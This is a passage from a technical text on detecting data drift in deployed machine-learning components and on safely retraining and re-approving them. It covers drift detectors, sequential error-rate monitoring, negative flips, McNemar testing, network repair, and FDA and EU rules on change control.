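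Some drift measures raise false alarms constantly when they have too little data. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring with no drift, using census records with 14 features. One of the detectors, the population stability index, comes from credit scoring. It divides each feature into bins and compares the share of records in each bin with the share in reference data. It raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on about 12 days with 150, and on none with 300. With ten bins, 50 records left only about five in each, so chance alone changed the shares considerably.

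Singh also reports that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised an alarm on fewer than one day in 30, and that correcting the threshold for the number of features reduced false alarms further. The published tables do not support the second claim, because the counts with and without the correction are identical. The first figure is also surprisingly low, because 14 independent tests at a 5 per cent level should produce an alarm on about 15 of the 30 days. The results for the population stability index are more believable, and they show why developers should run a detector on data without drift before they rely on it.

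### Alarms about changes that do no harm

A model may ignore the very feature that has changed. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, constructed such changes deliberately. The last layer of their chest X-ray models turns a list of internal features $h$ into outputs $z = Wh + b$. If a change $\delta$ satisfies $W\delta = 0$, then

$$W(h+\delta) + b = Wh + b,$$

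so the features change and the outputs do not. A monitor that compared internal features raised an alarm for all six such changes. One that compared the outputs raised none.

The study also altered real X-rays in 30 ways, for example by blurring them or changing the contrast, and ran two models on each version. The feature monitor raised an alarm in 97 per cent of these 60 cases and the output monitor in 52 per cent. Both monitors had false alarm rates of 3 to 7 per cent on unaltered images, so the feature monitor was detecting real changes. But the size of its signal was no better than a guess based on the average at predicting how much the models' probabilities had worsened.

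The shift in the average output probability predicted harm much better when Badea and colleagues measured harm by the squared gap between predicted probabilities and true outcomes. Its typical error was then less than half that of the guess. But when they measured harm by the fall in AUROC, it did 63 per cent worse than the guess. Developers therefore have to decide which kind of harm matters before they choose what to monitor. Neither model met the study's quality threshold, although two better models in a follow-up experiment reacted to the harmless changes in the same way.

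### SafeML and distance thresholds

SafeML is a method for deciding whether to trust a classifier while it is running by comparing its inputs with its training data (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2022, *Keep your Distance*). During training, developers store the distribution of each feature for each class. In service, the system collects a batch of inputs, groups them by the class the model assigns, and measures how far their distributions are from the stored ones. The distance may be the Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap or another measure, such as the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one distribution would have to move to match the other. If the distance is below a threshold, the system uses the model's output. If it is slightly above, the system collects more data, and if it is far above, a person or a backup takes over.

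Developers have to choose the batch size and the threshold. Farhad and colleagues calculated that a test on data from a driving simulator needed 91 samples, and increased this to 120, or four seconds at 30 frames per second. They set the initial threshold from the distance between the training data and inputs the model had misclassified. For one model, the average distance was 0.083 for misclassified inputs and 0.019 for correctly classified ones.

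These results make the task look easier than it is. An alarm counted as correct if the model had got all 120 samples in a batch wrong and as false if it had got about 80 per cent right, so the evaluation left out the many batches in between. In service, nobody can put all the errors into one batch without already knowing which outputs are wrong. The method was much worse at telling the two kinds of batch apart when simulated drivers drove dangerously. On traffic signs it separated errors from correct answers completely, but most of the errors came from a type of sign that the researchers had removed from the training data. SafeML is therefore better suited to detecting that a system has entered an unfamiliar environment than to measuring a small rise in its error rate.

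### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some methods try to estimate the error rate itself from unlabelled data. The simplest uses the model's average confidence. If outputs with a confidence of 0.9 are right 90 per cent of the time, and the same holds at every other confidence level, the average confidence equals the accuracy. Drift can make confidence a poor match for accuracy, and developers cannot tell whether this has happened without labels.

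*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) proposes training a second model to estimate the deployed model's errors. Developers use labelled data to choose a cut-off above which the estimated error is usually a real one. In service, they track the share of cases above the cut-off and raise an alarm when it grows significantly. The method depends on how well the second model predicts errors. When Badea and colleagues built a simplified version for chest X-rays, their error estimators explained only 6 and 8 per cent of the variation in errors between images, which they consider too weak for a fair test of the idea.

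No method of this kind can detect the change in the nodule guideline. If the model is fixed and the distribution of its inputs hasn't changed, the distributions of its outputs, confidence and internal features haven't changed either. Only the correct answer has changed, and the monitor never receives it.

### Tracking the error rate itself

With some labelled cases from service, developers can test whether the error rate has risen. Podkopaev and Ramdas do this in three steps:

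1. Before deployment, calculate an upper confidence bound $U$ on the error rate from a labelled test set, and choose a tolerance $\varepsilon$ for an increase that would be acceptable.
2. After each new labelled case, calculate a lower confidence bound $L_t$ on the average error rate in service so far.
3. Raise an alarm when $L_t > U + \varepsilon$.

The lower bound has to be of a special kind, because repeated checking makes errors more likely here just as it does in tests before approval. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated this with bounds that were meant to be wrong at most 10 per cent of the time. Under continuous checking, the share of runs with a false alarm from the ordinary bound soon exceeded 10 per cent. Their method uses a confidence sequence instead, a series of bounds that are all correct at once with a stated probability. If $\delta_S$ is the probability that $U$ is wrong and $\delta_T$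 the probability that any of the bounds $L_t$ is ever wrong, then

$$P(\text{a false alarm ever occurs}) \le \delta_S + \delta_T.$$

This holds no matter how often developers check or how the inputs change. In a test on handwritten digits, the method looked for a rise of 10 percentage points in the error rate. Blurring the digits and drawing zigzags over them did not consistently cause such a rise, but moving and slightly distorting them did, although a person would arguably see this as the mildest change. A monitor that responds to any visible difference would have treated the less harmful changes as more serious.

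A long period of good performance can delay the alarm, because $L_t$ refers to the average error rate since deployment. If the error rate is 1 per cent for the first 1,000 labelled cases and 2 per cent afterwards, the average takes another 1,000 cases to reach 1.5 per cent. To remedy this, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every case and raising an alarm as soon as any of these tests does. The guarantee then becomes an average of at least $1/\delta$ cases before a false alarm. With $\delta = 0.001$ and 20 labels a day, that is at least 50 days on average.

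Factories have long used a simpler method, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, and *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* lists several studies that apply it to medical AI. To detect a rise in the error rate from 1 to 2 per cent, the chart adds $\ln 2$, or 0.69, to a running total for every error and subtracts about 0.01 for every correct answer, so it takes about 68 correct answers to cancel one error. The total never goes below zero, so even a year of good results cannot offset new errors, and a cluster of them quickly pushes the total towards the alarm threshold.

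### How long detection takes

Suppose the error rate is 1 per cent and developers want to notice if it doubles. They accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise. With the normal approximation, the number of labelled cases they need is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.01 \times 0.99} + 0.842\sqrt{0.02 \times 0.98}}{0.02 - 0.01}\right)^2 \approx 790.$$

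Here 1.645 comes from the 5 per cent false alarm rate and 0.842 from the 80 per cent chance of detection. In 790 cases, developers would expect about 8 errors without drift and 16 with it, and would raise an alarm at 13 or more errors.

At 20 labels a day, collecting 790 takes about 40 days. A hospital that runs 500 scans a day through the model would have about 200 extra errors in that time, and the test would still miss one in five doublings of the error rate. Testing every week does not help much, because a test with 140 labels and a false alarm rate below 5 per cent has only a 15 per cent chance of detecting the doubling.

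The calculation is also optimistic, because it treats the original error rate as known. If the developers found 50 errors in 5,000 cases before approval, the upper bound on the original rate is 1.27 per cent. To show that the new rate is above 1.27 per cent, they need about 1,700 labels, or 85 days.

Individual situations are much harder to monitor. If 1 per cent of labelled cases show fog at dawn, labelling 20 cases a day provides one such case every five days, and collecting 790 would take nearly 11 years. Developers can shorten this by choosing which cases to label, but they first have to suspect a problem in that situation. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) lists the shortage of labels and identifying affected subgroups among the open problems in monitoring medical systems.

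Developers can estimate the error rate with fewer labels by combining them with a second model's judgements. Suppose the second model flags 3 per cent of 15,000 unlabelled outputs as wrong. On 1,000 labelled cases, it flags 3.5 per cent, but the true error rate is 2.5 per cent. Developers can subtract this one-point difference from the 3 per cent and estimate an error rate of 2 per cent. A poor second model makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

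In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) built this estimate into the test that Podkopaev and Ramdas proposed. They gradually added noise to small photographs and gave the monitor one labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The error rate passed the permitted limit at step 600. The monitor that used both kinds of image raised an alarm at about step 760, and one that used only labelled images did so at about step 800. A monitor that used only unlabelled images never raised an alarm. Adding unlabelled data reduced the delay by about a fifth, which is useful but modest. The experiment also allowed a 25 per cent probability of a false alarm, far more than most operators would accept.

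### Comparing detectors on known changes

*What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) tested drift detectors on artificial data streams of 20,000 cases. Some streams had no drift. In the others, either the inputs or the rule for the correct answer changed halfway through. Oda ran each kind of stream with ten random seeds.

| Detector | What it compares | False alarm rate | Missed changes | Delay (cases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
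| DDM | The model's errors | 65% | 5% | 21–660 |
| ADWIN | The model's errors | 18% | 60% in one type of stream | 56–5,320 |
| Page–Hinkley | The model's errors | 13% | 5% | 90–690 |
| D3 | Inputs only | 0% | Every change in the correct answer | 1,000 |
| Oda's monitor | Inputs, and answers given inputs | 0% | 0% | 500–1,650 |

D3 missed every change in the correct answer because a detector that doesn't use labels cannot detect such changes. The detectors that track the model's errors found most changes but also raised false alarms. When Oda made Page–Hinkley strict enough to avoid false alarms, it missed every change in one type of stream. No DDM setting avoided false alarms.

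Oda's own monitor made no mistakes in 40 runs, though its actual false alarm rate could still be up to about 9 per cent. It checks for changes in the inputs separately from changes in the relation between inputs and answers, so its alarms also indicate which has changed. This can save labels, because when only the inputs changed, retraining used 2,000 labels and improved accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. When the relation changed, retraining raised accuracy from 60 to 86 per cent in one type of stream. These streams are far simpler than road images, and developers testing their own method can easily favour it without meaning to.

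The experiment also showed that late labels delayed detection by the same number of cases. The monitor detected a change in the rule after 1,300 cases when labels arrived immediately, after 2,300 when they arrived 1,000 cases late, and after 3,300 when they arrived 2,000 cases late. If doctors can confirm a diagnosis only after six months, the delays calculated above therefore grow by six months.

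Retraining after every drift alarm can make a model worse, even when the alarms are correct. *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026) found that a higher number of correct alarms correlated with higher error in 12 of 29 combinations of model, detector and data, and with lower error in only two. These correlations don't establish cause, and they depended on how the study defined a correct alarm, but they are a good reason to investigate an alarm before changing the model.

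### Single inputs and clusters of alarms

All of these detectors need many cases, but a single unusual input can call for action at once because the system may be about to use a wrong output. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) combined three checks for a component that finds the runway during landing. The first uses position and attitude to check that the aircraft is inside the operational design domain, for example within 3 nautical miles of the runway and banking by no more than 10 degrees. The second rejects images whose brightness, saturation, contours or level of detail is extreme compared with the training images. The third runs after the model and compares the model's internal features with those from correct detections.

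The three checks cover different problems. A blurred lens does not change the aircraft's position, so the position check cannot detect it. An image can also look entirely normal and still lead to an error, which only the final check might detect.

Such checks do not reliably predict individual errors. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) cites a finding that most detectors of unusual inputs produce many false alarms and miss many of the model's failures. Frequent alarms are also hard to avoid in video. If four checks each reject 1 per cent of ordinary images, together they may reject up to 4 per cent, or more than one image a second at 30 frames per second.

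A cluster of alarms is more informative than a single alarm. Suppose the flicker assertion, which reports pedestrians who vanish for a frame, is triggered three times a day on average across a fleet of cars. If the alarms are independent, nine or more on one day would happen by chance about once in 260 days. If all nine come from the same junction, an engineer can watch nine short clips and may find that a new advertising screen dazzles the camera. The engineer can see the increase within a day without labelling a random sample, even if it would not show up in the fleet's average.

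An assertion can detect only the failures that trigger it, so developers still need some randomly chosen cases with correct answers, even after months without an alarm.

### Monitoring in practice and what regulators require

According to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, 58.1 per cent of a national sample of US hospitals monitored their medical AI systems after introducing them in 2024, and most of those did not check continuously for drift. The review also describes a deployed COVID-19 model whose AUROC stayed around 0.70 over 19 weeks but ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 between periods. A single evaluation in a good period would have overstated its performance. In *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, participants commonly reported problems with drift, which can result from ordinary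 changes such as a laboratory switching its equipment.

Automation can remove the labels that monitoring depends on. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* discusses systems in the United Kingdom that would report normal X-rays without a radiologist. Hospitals usually find mistakes by comparing one reader's report with another's, which is impossible if no person reads the image. The article proposes that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the system has called normal. If they read 20 a day, the delays calculated above apply. This sample reveals disease that the system has missed, but not healthy patients whom it has wrongly flagged. According to the article, reports of harm are insufficient on their own, because people report few of the incidents involving medical devices.

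The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on the systems' performance throughout their lifetime. In 2021, the US, Canadian and British medical regulators published guiding principles that call for monitoring deployed models and managing the risks of retraining. Neither document specifies how large a rise in errors the monitoring must detect or how quickly. A provider could formally comply with a test that takes years to detect a doubling of the error rate. An authority could prevent this by requiring the provider to state the smallest rise the monitoring will detect, the expected delay, the false alarm rate and the number of labels per day.

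Standards bodies have begun to cite specific methods. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) notes that DIN SPEC 92005, a German specification on uncertainty in machine learning, cites SafeML.

Where monitoring is weak, developers can limit how long they rely on the original evidence. In the stop-sign example, Kläs and colleagues estimate how the share of use outside the approved domain grows over time, based on where the vehicles drive and how often countries redesign their signs. Suppose testing has shown a dangerous error rate of at most 0.001, and the limit for all use is 0.002. Since the calculation assumes the component always fails outside its domain, the safety claim holds until about 0.1 per cent of use is outside it. If the developers expect use to reach that share in three years, they need new evidence or a new version by then.

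## Changing and maintaining an approved component

When monitoring shows that a component's error rate has risen, developers usually retrain the model. Before they release the new version, they have to find out what else the retraining changed.

### Why a small change can have effects anywhere

Engineers can often correct conventional software by adding a rule that applies only to the faulty case. A learned model has no separate rule for each case, because it uses the same weights for many different inputs. Suppose a very simple pedestrian detector measures how upright an object's outline is and how clearly the object has wheels, both on a scale from 0 to 1. It reports a pedestrian if

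$$0.7 \times \text{upright} + 0.3 \times \text{wheels} \ge 0.5.$$

A wheelchair user with values of 0.3 and 0.8 scores 0.45, so the detector misses that person. Raising the weight for wheels to 0.5 corrects this by raising the score to 0.61. But it also raises the score of a shopping trolley with values of 0.2 and 0.9 from 0.41 to 0.59, so the detector now reports the trolley as a pedestrian. An engineer can work out which other objects such a change affects when the detector has two weights, but nobody can when it has millions.

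*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley and colleagues at Google, made this problem widely known. Technical debt is the extra maintenance work that developers create for later when they take shortcuts now. The paper argued that machine-learning systems build it up especially quickly, partly because "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If developers add an input or alter the mix of training images, the model may use all its other inputs differently.

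They also argued that dependencies on data take more work to manage than dependencies on code, partly because developers have fewer tools for finding them. If a camera supplier changes how its software sharpens images, the detector may perform worse even though its own code hasn't changed. Improving one model can also make the system worse. Suppose developers train a second model to correct the first one's tendency to place pedestrians too far away. If they later fix the first model, the second will still correct for an error that no longer exists.

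*Scalability and Maintainability Challenges and Solutions in Machine Learning* (Shivashankar, Al Hajj and Martini, 2025) reviewed 124 papers, selected from over 17,000, and identified 41 maintainability challenges, 13 of which affect several stages of the work. It recommends keeping versions of the data and settings as well as the model, so that developers can compare versions and return to an earlier one. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023) found a lot of research on testing models by themselves but little on testing them after deployment.

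### When test cases go out of date

Drift can make the tests obsolete as well as the model. For example, one guideline lowered the size at which a lung nodule needs follow-up from 8 to 6 millimetres. Suppose a hospital's test suite has 1,000 scans, including 40 in which the largest nodule is between 6 and 8 millimetres and the stored answer is "no follow-up". The old model passes all 1,000 tests, while a model correctly retrained for the new guideline fails 40. Unless someone corrects the stored answers, the suite will block a needed update.

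Other test cases still have the right answer but are no longer relevant, for example because the hospital has replaced the scanner that produced the images. The new version's results on those images are weak evidence of how it will perform on current ones.

Developers therefore need to revise their tests, but this also lets them remove cases that the new version fails. To prevent this, they can set the criteria for removing cases before they see the new version's results. They should also run the old version on the revised suite, since a fair comparison requires testing both versions on the same cases.

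### Old errors fixed and new errors made

A negative flip is an input that the old version handled correctly and the new version gets wrong. Prediction churn is broader and covers every input on which the two versions give different outputs. For $N$ inputs $x_i$ with correct outputs $y_i$,

$$\text{negative flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big(f_{\text{old}}(x_i) = y_i,\; f_{\text{new}}(x_i) \ne y_i\big),$$

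$$\text{churn} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big(f_{\text{old}}(x_i) \ne f_{\text{new}}(x_i)\big).$$

Suppose developers test two versions of a nodule detector on the same 10,000 scans. The old version makes 100 errors and the new one makes 80:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,840 | 60 |
| Old version wrong | 80 | 20 |

The error rate has fallen from 1 to 0.8 per cent, so the update would pass a limit on the average error rate. But the new version fixed 80 old errors and introduced 60 new ones. The new errors make up three quarters of its mistakes and give a negative flip rate of 0.6 per cent.

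These new errors can be more dangerous than the old ones. Suppose radiologists have learned that the old version reliably finds nodules near the collarbone, so they spend less time checking there. If the new version misses nodules there, the radiologists are unlikely to notice. They may also keep double-checking areas where the new version has become reliable.

Negative flips occur even when developers change nothing on purpose. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compares two networks of the same design, trained on the same photographs from different random starting points. Both were 78.3 per cent accurate, but they disagreed on 10.4 per cent of the test images. The paper infers a negative flip rate of 5.2 per cent by assuming that each network was right in half of the disagreements. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because there are 1,000 classes and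 the networks can give different wrong answers for the same image.

Starting from the old model's weights only partly solves the problem. Yan and colleagues found that fine-tuned models still had negative flips.

### Testing the cases on which the versions disagree

When both versions are right, or both are wrong, a case does not help to show which is better. A paired test, known as McNemar's test, therefore uses only the cases where exactly one version is right. If the versions were equally good, each would win about half of these. With $b$ old errors fixed and $c$ new errors made, the test statistic is

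$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}} = \frac{80-60}{\sqrt{140}} \approx 1.7.$$

If the two versions were equally good, the new one would do this well by chance about 5 per cent of the time, so the evidence that it is better is only moderate. If it had instead fixed 20 errors and made no new ones, the totals would still be 100 and 80, but the chance of it being right in all 20 disagreements by luck would be about one in a million. Developers who report only the two error rates hide this difference.

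Pairing also reduces the number of labels needed. To find out which version makes fewer errors, annotators only need to label the scans on which the outputs differ (140 out of 10,000 in this example).

Developers would like to predict which inputs will flip without labelling any. In the experiments by Yan and colleagues, flipped images tended to have high uncertainty, but so did many images that did not flip. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined signals for language models, such as low confidence and the size of the change between the two versions' outputs, and reported that none worked universally.

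### Training that preserves correct answers

The easiest way to avoid negative flips is to keep the old model, but then nothing improves. Developers want the new model to imitate the old one where it was right and differ where it was wrong. Focal distillation, the method Yan and colleagues propose, adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

$$\sum_i \big[\alpha + \beta\,\mathbf{1}(f_{\text{old}}(x_i) = y_i)\big]\, D_i.$$

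$D_i$ is the distance between the two models' output scores for image $i$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 5$, this distance is weighted six times as heavily for an image that the old model classified correctly as for one it got wrong.

Yan and colleagues tested the method on several kinds of update. All figures are percentages of test images. For updates that added classes, the results cover only images from the original classes.

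| Change | Old error rate | New error rate, ordinary training | Negative flips | New error rate, focal distillation | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same network, trained again | 30.24 | 30.29 | 6.44 | 30.47 | 2.35 |
| Larger network | 30.24 | 25.85 | 4.89 | 26.53 | 2.92 |
| Twice as many images per class | 28.58 | 23.65 | 3.98 | 24.77 | 2.85 |
| 500 classes added to 500 | 19.30 | 23.65 | 8.05 | 25.11 | 7.37 |
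| Larger network and more images | 35.34 | 23.81 | 3.56 | 27.90 | 2.44 |

When developers retrain the same network, focal distillation prevents almost two thirds of the flips with very little loss of accuracy. It is much less attractive when the update would bring a large improvement. In the last row, it prevents flips on about 1 per cent of the images but leaves the total error rate 4 points higher, because it trains the new model to match a much worse one. The weights also need careful tuning. When Yan and colleagues raised $\beta$ to 20 for the retrained network, flips rose to 6.94 per cent, more than without the method.

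Averaging the outputs of 16 networks worked even better for the retrained network, reducing flips to 1.70 per cent and the error rate to about 26 per cent. But it requires about 16 times as many parameters, which is often too many for a vehicle's computer.

Added classes are difficult because they compete with the old ones. A detector that learns to recognise e-scooter riders may start to label some pedestrians as riders. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by adding a fixed bonus to the scores of the new classes during training, so the network must give an old class a larger lead to classify its images correctly. The developers remove the bonus after training, and the lead remains. Because this larger lead makes the new classes harder to recognise, the network also learns from a second model trained on all classes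 in the ordinary way.

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, ordinary retraining with more classes raised the error rate on the old classes from 25.55 to 28.40 per cent. It also produced 9.15 per cent negative flips, which are images that the old model classified correctly and the new one got wrong. The best-balanced version of the new method reduced the old-class error rate to 24.68 per cent and negative flips to 6.09 per cent. The error rate over all classes was almost the same, at 32.76 per cent compared with 32.88 per cent for ordinary retraining. The main added work is training the second model. With the new method, about one image in 16 still went from right to wrong, which is far too many for most safety-relevant uses.

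### Regression sets and limits on negative flips

None of these training methods guarantees a particular result, so developers still have to test the new version. A fixed regression set contains cases that every version must handle correctly, such as a child stepping out from behind a parked van. It works well for known cases where a new error would be unacceptable, but like any set of chosen cases, it does not show how the model performs on other cases.

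A large regression set can also lead developers to reject a better model. If they drew 500 scans at random from those the old nodule detector got right, the new version would fail at least one about 95 per cent of the time, even though it reduces errors by a fifth. Under a rule that allows no failures, they would then have to reject the update.

They can instead limit the negative flip rate. *Reference-Tail Trust* (2026) uses the exact binomial bound, counting each negative flip in the test as a failure. For 60 flips in 10,000 scans, the upper bound at 95 per cent confidence is about 0.74 per cent, so the new detector would meet a limit of 1 per cent but not one of 0.5 per cent. If developers release the update only when it passes every required test, they can use the full 5 per cent error probability for each test, as they can when approval requires every operating situation to pass.

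*Reference-Tail Trust* also points out that an output must change to go from right to wrong, so the flip rate cannot exceed the churn. Developers can measure churn without labels. If two versions disagree on 1,500 of a million unlabelled images, negative flips affect at most 0.15 per cent of them. This check is easy and strict for minor updates, but useless for major updates meant to change many outputs.

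Developers could also build the limit into training. According to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), Xie and colleagues require a flip rate of zero, or below a constant, but then relax this into a penalty much like focal distillation. The final model may therefore exceed the limit.

### Repairing particular errors

If developers know exactly which inputs a network gets wrong, they can try to correct only those. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) describes how to find the smallest change to one layer's weights that corrects a list of errors. This is normally difficult because changing a weight can also change which neurons are active. The method therefore uses two copies of the network. The original determines which neurons are active, and the altered copy calculates the values. The output then depends linearly on the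 changes to the layer, so a standard algorithm can find the smallest change that corrects the errors.

The repair guarantees correct outputs for the listed inputs, but a small change in weights can still cause errors on other inputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur measure these errors on other test images but do not bound them. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2022) adds a small patch network that acts only around the faulty input, leaving outputs for distant inputs unchanged. This guarantee is much stronger. For photographs, however, the patched region is usually tiny, so each patch corrects few of the images a camera will produce.

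The safety net for collision avoidance has no side effects, because it stores a correction for each wrong table entry and does not change the network. A pedestrian detector cannot use stored corrections, because the camera will almost never produce exactly the same image twice.

### Reusing proofs after an update

A proof about the old network does not apply to the new one, but parts of it may be reusable. The small network that slows a delivery robot had the output $y = h_1 + h_2$, and the proof that $y$ never exceeds 1.5 split the positions into those right and left of the middle. Suppose retraining changes the output to $y = 1.2h_1 + 0.9h_2$. The same two cases now give maximums of 1.2 and 0.9, so the requirement still holds, and the tool does not have to search for a split again.

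The developers could even verify some updates in advance, because the requirement is certain to hold as long as neither output weight exceeds 1.5 and the rest of the network stays the same. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) develops the related idea of certifying that an update stays within limits its developers have declared.

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that reuses the record of how the old proof divided the problem into cases. On average, the tool verified updated image classifiers 2.4 times as fast as starting from scratch, and updated ACAS Xu networks 3.8 times as fast. This helps when the weight changes are small. After complete retraining, the neurons may have entirely different roles, so the old division is unlikely to help.

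Developers also need to check whether regions they had proved safe remain safe after an update. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes robustness negative flips, where the old version withstood small changes to an input and the new one does not. An ordinary regression test can miss these because the new version may still be right on the unchanged input.

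### Approving changes in advance

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medical devices, including software that analyses scans. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and generally requires another submission for later changes. A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer get specific future changes approved along with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes what a plan should contain, and the agency issued the current version in August 2025.

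The plan has three parts. A description of modifications lists the intended changes, such as retraining to reduce false alarms. A modification protocol specifies how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each update, and which criteria the update must meet. An impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

For each update, the manufacturer tests the new version on data kept separate from training and compares it with both the original device and the most recent version. If the manufacturer compared each update only with its predecessor and allowed a loss of 2 percentage points of sensitivity each time, five updates could lose 10 points. A comparison with only the original would allow a later version to lose all the improvements made since then and still pass. If an update fails the criteria and the manufacturer cannot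 resolve the failure, it must record the failure and not release the update.

The guidance gives hypothetical examples of what a plan does and does not allow. A manufacturer of patient-monitoring software may retrain it to raise fewer false alarms, provided that its sensitivity stays within an agreed margin. If the retrained model can also predict a crisis before it begins, the manufacturer needs a new submission to advertise that ability. In another example, a manufacturer makes a change to ventilator software that the FDA approved as part of the plan, but has to determine the correct answers by a different method from the one in the protocol. That manufacturer also needs a new submission.

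These criteria mostly concern average performance, overall and in subgroups. The FDA comes closer to addressing negative flips in one of its suggested questions, which is whether manufacturers will rerun earlier patients' data on the updated model and tell users about clinically meaningful differences.

### An update made under a plan

Fibresolve analyses chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs. Its change plan allowed the developers to add a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (2026), the developers, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, compared both versions on the same 300 patients.

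| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease identified | 34 of 83 | 37 of 83 |
| Patients without it correctly classified | 188 of 217 | 191 of 217 |
| Total errors | 78 | 72 |

The two versions disagreed on 10 of the 300 patients. Since there are only two possible answers, one version must have been right each time. The new version fixed 8 errors and made 2 new ones. Both new errors were among the 137 patients with thin-slice diagnostic scans, the kind the software is meant for. With a sample of this size, the true rate of new errors could still be as high as 2.1 per cent.

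The study reports a p-value of 1.00 for McNemar's test, which shows no sign of a difference. That value is consistent with comparing how often each version indicated the disease, which was 63 times for both. The relevant test compares which version was right. Only one version was right in 10 cases, split 8 to 2, which gives a p-value of about 0.11. Neither result shows that version 2 is better.

The plan required evidence that sensitivity and specificity had not fallen by more than 10 percentage points. The update met this easily, but the margin is generous. A 10-point fall in sensitivity would mean missing about 8 more of the 83 patients with the disease, in addition to the 49 the original version missed. The developers also reused data from the patients in the study that had supported the original approval. This makes the comparison between versions precise, but it doesn't show how the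 update performs at new hospitals or on more recent patients.

For 29 patients without a lung-capacity measurement, the software kept using version 1, so negative flips were impossible. Keeping the old version for cases where the new one offers no benefit is a simple way to limit the side effects of an update.

### Plans compared with full re-approval

Few manufacturers use these plans. *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Of these, 43, or 5.4 per cent, had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). For 72 per cent of the plans, public documents covered all four elements the researchers looked for. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*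 gives a higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices, or 16.7 per cent. The two counts are hard to reconcile, because if both were right, there would be only 15 plans for 2023 and 2025 combined.

Both studies counted plans but did not examine the results of updates made under them. Fibresolve is a single favourable example from its own developers, so it remains unclear whether updates made under a plan are as safe as those the FDA reviews individually.

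Full re-approval means that someone outside the company examines the evidence for the new version itself, but it delays the release. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) reports that in July 2023, only 7 of 35 European certification bodies on one tracking list offered an audit within a year. If a hospital used the nodule detector on 500 scans a day, waiting a year for the new version would mean about 365 additional errors. Slow approval also discourages manufacturers from making small improvements.

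The EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification unless, as in the American plans, the provider described the change in advance, in this case in the original assessment. But *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the description must be. If "periodic retraining on new data" were enough, a provider could change the model's behaviour almost without limit. An authority could prevent this by requiring the provider to state in advance the accuracy required in each situation and the largest acceptable negative flip rate.

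### Measuring maintainability itself

Before approving the first version of a component, an authority might also want to know how easily developers can change it safely. The best-known proposal is the *ML Test Score*, which Breck and colleagues published in 2017. It lists 28 checks in four groups: data, model, infrastructure and monitoring. A team receives half a point for each check it carries out manually and a full point for each automated one. The final score is the lowest of the four group totals, so good monitoring cannot compensate for poor data checks.

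The checklist measures a team's practices rather than the results of its updates, so a team with a high score could still produce many negative flips. *MLTEing Models* (Maffey, Cruickshank and colleagues, 2023) also criticises the checklist for not linking the evidence to a system's requirements. The paper's own framework makes this link by having teams agree on requirements, define acceptable values for each measurement and record the results. However, it evaluates models in general and does not produce a maintainability score, and Maffey and colleagues had not yet tested it empirically when they published it.

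*One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) treats the accuracy of a system that developers will retrain as a property of the training recipe, not of one trained model. It proposes that developers measure an upper bound on the probability that the recipe produces a model below a stated standard. This bound is closer to maintainability because it indicates how often retraining will produce an acceptable version. It does not include the labour involved or the number of old answers that change, and it applies only while the recipe and the kind of data remain the same.

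Collecting the evidence also takes many training runs. Under the zero-failure rule, developers would need 59 independent runs that all meet the standard to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than 5 per cent of runs fall below it. Twenty successful runs would show only that the failure probability is below about 14 per cent, at the same confidence.

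## Describing edge cases so that people can act on them

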